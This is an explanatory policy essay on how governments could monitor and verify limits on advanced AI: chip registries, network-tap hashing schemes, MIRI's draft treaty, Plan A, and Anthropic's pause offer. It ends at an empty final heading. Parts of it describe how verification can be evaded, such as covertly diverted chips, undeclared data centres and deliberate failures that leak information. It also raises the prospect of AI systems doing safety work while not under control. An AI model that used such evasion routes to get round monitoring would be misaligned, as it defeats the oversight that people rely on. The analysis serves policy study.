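Inspectors could ignore nearly all of the world's computers. Belfield reports that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. He suggests a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could then check a random sample.

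Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips and a buyer has secretly moved 100,000 of them. Auditors who ask to see 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the buyer has moved only 100 chips, the auditors would have to check about 300,000 for the same chance. Light monitoring can therefore catch someone assembling a giant data centre, but it would probably miss someone assembling a small one.

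Advanced chips are also hard to stockpile, because new generations make them outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer. But a cheat doesn't always need the newest chips, and smuggling is a bigger problem than the relatively small one Belfield described in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

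Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear analogy in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, since the core techniques are well known and adversaries can match the leading systems within months. Models that anyone can download are also only months behind them. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo a control that relied on one chokepoint.

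The disagreement is partly about what the control is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes controlling whoever is building the most advanced systems at a given time from keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals. She thinks chip controls are much more realistic for the first aim because the cost of a fixed ability falls so quickly.

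If that cost fell tenfold every year, an ability that took $1 billion to create would cost $1 million after three years and $10,000 after five. A handful of companies could afford it at first, then thousands, then millions of people. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Soil naturally contains a little uranium, so officials would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land. Monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective.

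So Belfield has the better case about the frontier, and Kapoor and Narayanan about fixed abilities. Belfield's case still depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and he acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would weaken his proposals.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI companies found a danger that consists almost entirely of knowledge. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

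The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government reportedly wanted a pause in research as well as secrecy. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the National Security Agency's request. One source said Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

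Reuters reports that the agency is now considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work, and the agency might see any significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

At first glance, the threat to encryption looks controllable. VandeHei names only three companies and says they believe they could plausibly break encryption if they devoted enough computing power to it. Governments would therefore have only a few companies to deal with and, for now, a chokepoint.

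The other two conditions are nearly absent. Cryptographers learn to trust a code by trying to break it, so a defender does the same mathematics as an attacker. A finished method could also fit in a small computer file. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium because some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' own account supports her argument, since two of them found weaknesses separately within months. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

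The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause could have cut the American lead by about two-thirds.

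The United States also tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software, and that protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. The 2026 findings are more likely to stay secret because the companies have not published them, but that advantage probably won't last long.

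Secrecy may need to last only until people have moved to cryptography that lacks the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, small firms and old devices will take much longer, and in 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for its own move. Switching later also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and could decrypt once the method is known.

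Keeping the attack methods secret seems sensible, even if others eventually rediscover them. A long pause in research is harder to justify, because it also stops defenders from learning which codes they can still trust.

### Making the danger less harmful

People can replace weak codes without identifying the attackers. Bostrom's idea of differential technological development applies the same logic more widely. Even if a harmful invention is inevitable in the long run, its timing matters, so the aim is to have protection in place before the danger arrives or soon afterwards.

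Suppose a new weapon carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence is in place. If the defence arrives ten years after the weapon, the total risk is about 40 per cent. If it arrives two years after, the risk is just under 10 per cent. The reduction is the same whether researchers develop the defence eight years sooner or controls delay the weapon by eight years, so even an imperfect control can be useful if someone is working on the defence in the meantime.

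Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wants faster progress on technologies that make attacks harder, such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and better tools for checking information. He prefers defences that people can adopt without giving a central authority more power, because a government that controls everyone in order to protect them creates a new danger.

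Defence and attack often use the same knowledge, though. A laboratory that studies how a virus escapes vaccines may also learn how to make it worse. Buterin does not rely entirely on defence. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested that industrial-scale AI hardware could stop working unless international bodies approved its use every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would be a very strong control on hardware, but it would not involve watching people.

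In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risks. They call it currently the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs protection that works even when attackers have them.

Computer security offers some encouragement. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools, many of them free to download, have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund AI-assisted testing for them.

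Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals for biology are targeted controls, including better DNA screening and tracking access to dangerous materials, so in practice their approach differs less from Belfield's than the word "resilience" suggests. Both approaches restrict physical steps in a dangerous process, but Kapoor and Narayanan would rather restrict steps close to the attack than the release of AI models.

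They also explain why governments neglect this work. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies and local organisations, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Restriction is also more satisfying, because it puts the burden on the companies that people blame for the risk. This is a serious weakness in the resilience position, because these defences can't protect anyone unless governments fund them.

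### Where defence can replace monitoring

Defence can replace much of the monitoring when it works against every attacker, is in place before the weapon spreads, and does not have to be perfect. Secure software and new encryption codes come closest to meeting these conditions. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its software, for example, it doesn't need to know who might have exploited it.

Infectious disease is a more mixed case, because imperfect measures can stop some outbreaks but not others. Suppose each person with a virus infects three others on average. If cleaner air halves the spread and masks halve it again, each person infects only 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would otherwise infect eight others, the same measures still leave two new infections per case, so the outbreak keeps growing.

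Even then, the defences reduce the share of attempts that surveillance must stop. In the earlier calculation, with 8,000 attempts and 100 million deaths per successful attack, 12 successes would cause devastation. To be 99 per cent sure of avoiding that, a surveillance system had to miss no more than one attempt in 1,500, or about five of the 8,000 on average. If better defences cut the toll to 1 million per attack, devastation would take 1,200 successes, and the system could miss about one attempt in seven. The first standard would be very hard to meet, but ordinary policing and DNA screening might meet the second.

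Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer. But building a vaccine factory may take longer than developing the next AI model, and Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

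Some dangers may have no affordable defence. Bostrom suggests that this may be true of nuclear weapons, in which case a world where they were easy to make would remain permanently vulnerable. The case for total surveillance is strongest for a weapon like that, with no chokepoint and no defence, because neither targeted coordination nor resilience offers much hope.

Real nuclear weapons are different because the material is hard to make. Advanced AI may be similar, at least for a while. Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover the risk of people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves, because humanity has no experience of adapting to that. Better hospitals or software also would not stop two governments from racing to build such systems. To address those risks, governments would have to restrain the developers themselves. The supply of advanced chips is a practical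 place to start because only a few companies can provide them.

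## How agreements on advanced AI would be verified

Governments that agreed to restrain AI developers would have to confirm that every party's declared computers follow the rules, and that nobody is running large computers they haven't declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break this into four tasks:

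1. Check that developers' records of what they ran are accurate.
2. Test whether the models, data and code in those records meet the agreed standards.
3. Account for everything else the known data centres did.
4. Look for data centres that nobody has declared.

If agreements covered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, inspectors could ignore nearly all ordinary computing. Inspectors would have much the same tasks whatever the rule. Governments might cap the size of training runs, or forbid companies to release a model widely until tests show how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In both cases, inspectors would first need to know which model, data and code the computers were using.

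### One check from start to finish

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree that large data centres may run only models that both have approved. B declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, and A wants to check it.

The check begins at the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors who record every chip that leaves the factories will know how many B has received since the agreement began. Chips that B bought earlier are harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems found through public information, and estimates that these are only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. A would also need sales records, electricity data, satellite images and its own intelligence.

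Inspectors then visit the declared site and count the chips. If they find 100,000 but sales records show that the owner received 110,000, B has to explain where the other 10,000 are.

A can't tell from the count what the chips are doing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes a way for A to find out without seeing B's secrets. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that carry data in and out of each group of chips. For every batch of data, the tap calculates a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who later has the original data can recalculate the hash, and the slightest change to the data would produce a different one, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The tap sends A only the hashes, and B keeps the data. A simple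 glass splitter in the cable gives B a copy of everything the tap sends, so B can confirm that it sends nothing but hashes.

Later, A picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. B feeds the data into a secure room inside its own data centre, where each country has a computer that it trusts. Both computers check that the data match the hashes, then rerun the original calculation to see whether an approved model produced the recorded answers. They can also search the answers for forbidden uses. Only the verdict leaves the room, and only after the two computers agree on it.

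*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar test in a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Either arrangement is meant to ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because A learns whether B complied but not what B's users asked or how B's models work. A's computer could still leak information through deliberate failures. Each failure reveals one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many failures to tolerate.

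Random sampling makes the system affordable. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one piece in a million broke the rules, a random sample of a million pieces a day would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one violation on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days.

B fails the check outright if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, B may have lied about which model it used, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two countries' computers produce different results from each other, they release nothing and an investigation begins.

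If malfunctions spoiled one check in a million, A would get about one false alarm a day. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring them all would let cheats blame their violations on malfunctions. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to learn the typical faults through testing beforehand, and to agree on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a clear finding of error or bad faith.

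He doesn't say what those steps should be. A reasonable start would be to check another hundred records from the same machine. If faults were independent, another mismatch would appear by chance only about once in 10,000 such checks, so it would point to a persistent problem. Inspectors would then have to examine the machine to find out whether it was broken or someone had tampered with it. If they still couldn't tell, diplomats would have to decide, and no technical design can settle their decision in advance.

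### What works today and what needs years

Nobody has built a complete system for verifying agreements on advanced AI. Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify an agreement to pool their chips in a joint project, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to check that nobody is misusing the pooled chips. Governments couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect they could within about five years if they made a serious effort. Rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify even then, because the weapons move around and armies won't reveal how they work.

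Their optimism about data centres is more convincing because they assumed conditions that would make verification harder: developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and the rules would cover even secret military uses.

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

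| Approach | What it offers | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The most detailed record of what a chip did | Some exist, but a rival may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of the data passing between chips, including older ones | Engineers still have to design suitable taps and a reliable way to analyse the data |
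| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | A test of whether declared work adds up to the chips' total activity | Researchers have not solved how to predict the readings or catch faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a violation | Nearly ready, but loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
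| National intelligence | Information that a country gathers without its rival's consent | Already in use, but third parties can't easily check it |

New security features inside chips would probably take the longest. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and that replacing old chips with new ones would take several years. External devices can use older and simpler electronics, so engineers might be able to build and install them after several months of focused work. Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to make complex chips that two rivals both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. External devices therefore seem more promising for agreements between rivals.

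Even the simpler devices need a lot of testing. Regularly wiping a computer's memory, for example, would make it harder to build up an unapproved model a little at a time. But in a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack of chips and prove it had done so, which is too long for a data centre to do every day.

Several weak methods can be fairly strong together. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, the combined chance would be 88 per cent. But a government that frightened its scientists into silence would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and spying. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would fall to 76 per cent. The methods closest to ready also depend most on people, and a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only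 after it had run for well over a decade.

Verification can also work perfectly and achieve nothing if the rule is a poor one. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a model scored below a limit on a safety test without anyone knowing whether the test measured the real danger. They also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow useful research and concentrate power. If a monitoring device can also switch chips off, for instance, they suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

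### A halt: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the treaty's main limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It proposes banning runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing AI models.

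Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A banned run would therefore be impractical outside a monitored facility. The same chips would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so for runs just above that lower threshold the authorities would have to rely more on people reporting what they do.

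Coalition governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Technical devices might later replace some of their visits.

The most controversial part is a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues argue that the limits on chips would fail without it. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would no longer be monitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress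 at the usual rate.

Research leaves few physical traces, so inspectors would have to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Self-driving cars and other specialised AI would be exempt.

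This group is small compared with the world's population, but monitoring it would cover what people think about and discuss, which is closer to surveillance than anything in the chip rules. The monitoring also assumes that AI research needs human researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once an AI can do much of the research itself, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but more than a year later, that is much less certain.

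### A managed race: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story. The story is not meant as a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal that delays it until 2040. AI keeps improving in the meantime, under a limit on its abilities that both countries raise together.

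Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes the two countries taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centres are the size of small cities and manufacturers know who bought the rest. It expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare, which is at the optimistic end of the estimates, given that many of the devices are untested.

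Some data centres would run only approved models. Others would be used for training and experiments, and almost all their code, results and records would be public. The models' trained parameters would stay inside to prevent theft. The AI Futures Project hopes that thousands of outside experts would notice dangerous work that a few government auditors might miss, and that companies would stop racing for breakthroughs they would immediately have to share.

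Openness would also help any covert project. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of new algorithmic ideas would leak to such projects under full openness, compared with about half if auditors published edited reports and 14 per cent if researchers worked in isolation. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Its plan also slows the search for better algorithms and relies on more chips for progress, since a covert project can copy an idea much more easily than it can acquire a million chips.

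### What a covert project could hold

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes the project's more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project is 80 per cent confident in this range and assumes that the American side is competent. If the true share is equally likely to fall above or below the range, there is a one in ten chance that it exceeds 1.4 per cent, so the 98.5 per cent is a cautious estimate but not a guarantee. Members of the team had different intuitions about the numbers and say they remain very uncertain.

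The middle estimate of the project's computing power is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find it later. That is about 0.75 per cent of the world's computing power in 2029 in the story, which is equivalent to about 200 million H100s. At the same speed per chip as before, 1.5 million H100s could in theory perform 10^24 operations in about 22 minutes. A project that Plan A treats as tolerable could therefore do many training runs a day of the size MIRI wants to ban.

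The two designs rest on different ideas of what makes a covert project dangerous. MIRI's draft is meant to keep everyone below a fixed amount of computing power, on the premise that any superintelligence threatens everyone. Plan A is meant to keep cheaters far behind the open projects. Alexander reports an estimate that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That is plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power, but one big improvement in algorithms could greatly shorten that time. A commenter on the follow-up post assumes that a human brain needs about one petaflop (10^15 operations) a second, in which case the covert project would already have enough hardware for over a million brains.

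Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a project with 1.5 million H100s. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, though newer chips would need less power for the same work. An AI Futures Project member is very confident that, by 2040 in the story, lie detectors and better verification technology would reveal even a project a third that size. Without that technology, the member is less sure but still thinks detection is very likely.

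### Who would decide

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Slow progress and reach superintelligence around 2040 |
| What it bans | Training above 10^24 operations, and some AI research | Models above a rising limit, and practices that governments agree are unsafe |
| Whom it watches | Chip makers, owners of more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, and AI researchers | Chip makers, nearly all AI data centres, and the research inside them |
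| How intrusively | Physical access to chips, interviews and intelligence work | Auditors and recording devices in data centres, and public research records |
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, perhaps with others later | The United States and China, by bargaining |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project | Either country can halt or destroy the other's chips, and expects the same in return |

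Plan A would monitor fewer people's professional conversations than MIRI's draft would, but far more of the public's use of AI. This has led to a dispute over privacy. Plan A would also require many more decisions. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

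A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that this leaves out the main thing an international agreement is supposed to provide, a way to settle disputes without a test of strength. An AI Futures Project member replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that muddling through with good information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but each government would have to accept the deal before knowing how a dispute could be decided against it. MIRI's council has a similar weakness because two members with one vote each can deadlock, though fixed thresholds would at least give them less to argue about.

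As a last resort, Plan A gives each side the power to destroy the other's computing. Like nuclear deterrence, this is meant to work because neither side could use that power without losing its own chips. The reviewer objects that no clear signal would show when to use it, which is also a problem for deterrence by sabotage. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also gain by destroying everyone's chips, for reasons unrelated to safety.

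The designs also differ on how to use the extra time. In Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and then stops there for some years. During that time it works on making superintelligence safe, while guards and other AI systems watch it closely. Scher and colleagues think a plan like this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because the AI systems doing the safety work might be unable to solve the problem or might not be under control. Alexander mainly worries that the deal would collapse before a longer halt was over. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years.

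Collapse would be more dangerous under Plan A, however, because the world would have built many more chips. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly switch them to training much more powerful AI. MIRI's draft has a milder version of this problem, as it lets existing chips stay in use. The two organisations' positions are also closer than they appear in the table. An AI Futures Project member wrote that Plan S, the scenario's alternative of a full shutdown, might even be better than Plan A.

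### Anthropic's offer to pause

No government has adopted either design, but Anthropic, a leading AI company, has asked for part of what they would provide. In an essay on 4 June 2026, the company warned that AI might soon design and build its own successors. It said AI had not yet reached that point but might do so before most institutions were ready. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

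Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would want several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

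The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow down. The offer also requires little of Anthropic for now, because the means of verifying a pause don't exist yet, though it does remove one excuse for not developing them.

American companies would also face a legal obstacle. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause is, in form, a deal to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification, since the Supreme Court once rejected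 an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

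| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still open to challenge |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High |

Firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement under antitrust law. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages. Felstead suggests that regulators issue guidance on safety agreements, or that Congress require developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies that obey such a law would not be conspiring. For the same reason, antitrust law is much less of a problem for a treaty that governments carry out through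 legislation, as both MIRI's draft and Plan A would require.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun working inside two of the leading companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to what Anthropic employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

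OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors are much better placed than outsiders to notice if a company misdescribes its models or ignores its own safety rules. They could not verify an international pause, since they work in only two American companies and depend on voluntary agreements with them, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. China would also have little reason to rely on a few Americans whose reports an American company can redact.

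The arrangement is still useful practice. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including voluntary ones run by companies, to find out which methods work before governments need them. METR now works inside two direct competitors, so it could compare them by the same standards. It could also become the shared auditor, under separate contracts, in the version of a pause that Felstead considers easier to defend.

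### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

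The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States and China. But the four subjects don't include counting chips or limiting training, so the Compact would be closer to a declaration of principles than to MIRI's draft or Plan A. The staged version of MIRI's agreement also begins modestly, with measures to build confidence and transparency, and adds binding limits later. Of the Compact's four subjects, independent checks would do most to prepare for such limits, provided governments let foreign inspectors take part.

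## Whether narrow monitoring of AI would stay narrow

Soon after the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, critics called its controls on AI chips a "global panopticon". Under the plan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, which is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. The more serious worry is that the monitoring would widen. Governments could use the monitoring equipment to read what people ask AI systems to do. And if dangerous AI became cheap to train, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers and ever more people.

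### The comparison with medicines

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, answered the critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

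Alexander compares these rules with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Drug factories and pharmacies must also register, admit inspectors and prove their stock is secure. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but most people who don't make the drug never notice the rules, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. He guesses that Plan A would add a few per cent to the price of AI chips and make the chip industry one of the most tightly regulated in America, with little effect on anyone else's freedom.

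Many of the checks already exist. According to Alexander, rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 require AI chipmakers to identify their customers, as banks do, and to show that those customers identify their own. Chipmakers must also certify the buyers' physical security and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful the chips are. Hardly anyone objected, but the rules were part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, so they are a weaker precedent for inspecting every large data centre in the United States.

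The comparison works well for factories, but medicine rules also reach patients. Pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can search to spot addiction. In 2012 the US Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records from Oregon's database to use as evidence, without a judge's approval. Oregon went to court, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not insist on a court order.

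Bank reporting requirements have also widened, though no one decided that they should. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold stayed the same for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold, so the rule came to cover transactions worth much less in real terms. These precedents support Alexander's claim that ordinary regulation doesn't produce a dictatorship, but they also show that a narrow rule can expand with little notice.

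Alexander accepts that enforcement can do more damage than the rule itself. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to street searches and police raids without warning. Police use such methods partly because so many people can make or smuggle illegal drugs. Chip rules can remain as mild as the rules for Xanax factories only while dangerous AI depends on equipment that very few companies can make.

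### What a data centre could reveal

The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses more on the data passing through the chips than on who owns them. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI. If people use AI to plan businesses, design products and run election campaigns, and all of that AI runs in data centres with monitoring devices on the cables, a government could read most of what matters in society. The review compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

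Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, which means an AI company doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Some companies already offer it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises it to eligible business customers, whose content OpenAI's staff normally can't review. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, so that its staff can check and report them.

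Safety concerns are already making that promise harder to keep. Some misuse becomes apparent only across several conversations, and OpenAI reports that customers have had to let the provider store sensitive content in order to use some recent models. OpenAI's own approach is to have software look for patterns while the text stays on the customer's computers or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. If the software finds something, OpenAI's staff learn the type of problem and how serious it is, but don't see the text. The company was testing this with early customers in August 2026.

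Zero data retention limits storage and doesn't prevent access. A model has to read a question to answer it, so anyone who controls the machine at that moment could make a copy. It also conflicts with verification. In the design described in the previous section, the operator keeps the data so that inspectors can later rerun a random sample, and nobody can rerun a conversation that no longer exists. This probably explains why Plan A limits how much computing can be private. The reviewer reports these worldwide caps:

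| What happens to the data | Cap, in H100 equivalents | Share if every cap were full |
|---|---|---|
| No retention | 100,000 | 0.0001 per cent |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention (presumably, operators keep a random share) | 100 million | 0.1 per cent |
| No promise of deletion | 100 billion | 99.9 per cent |

Even the smallest cap would leave room for ordinary conversation. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a fairly modest model needs 200 billion operations for each token. Then 100,000 chips could process about 17 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,600 words for each of 8 billion people. That is enough for a private chat about an illness or a divorce, but far too little for AI agents that do a day's office work, which can use millions of tokens each. Much of the unprotected computing would presumably go to robots and industrial research, but it would also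 include most people's work, and only fairly weak models would be fully private.

The reviewer's strongest objection is that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the chip agreement, but none to make either country respect its citizens' privacy. Each country has an interest in enforcing only the chip agreement. The United States would be in danger if China secretly trained a forbidden model, so it would have a reason to respond, but it loses nothing if China reads its own citizens' conversations. A commenter on the review asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could have the same plan without zero data retention.

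### Compared with what?

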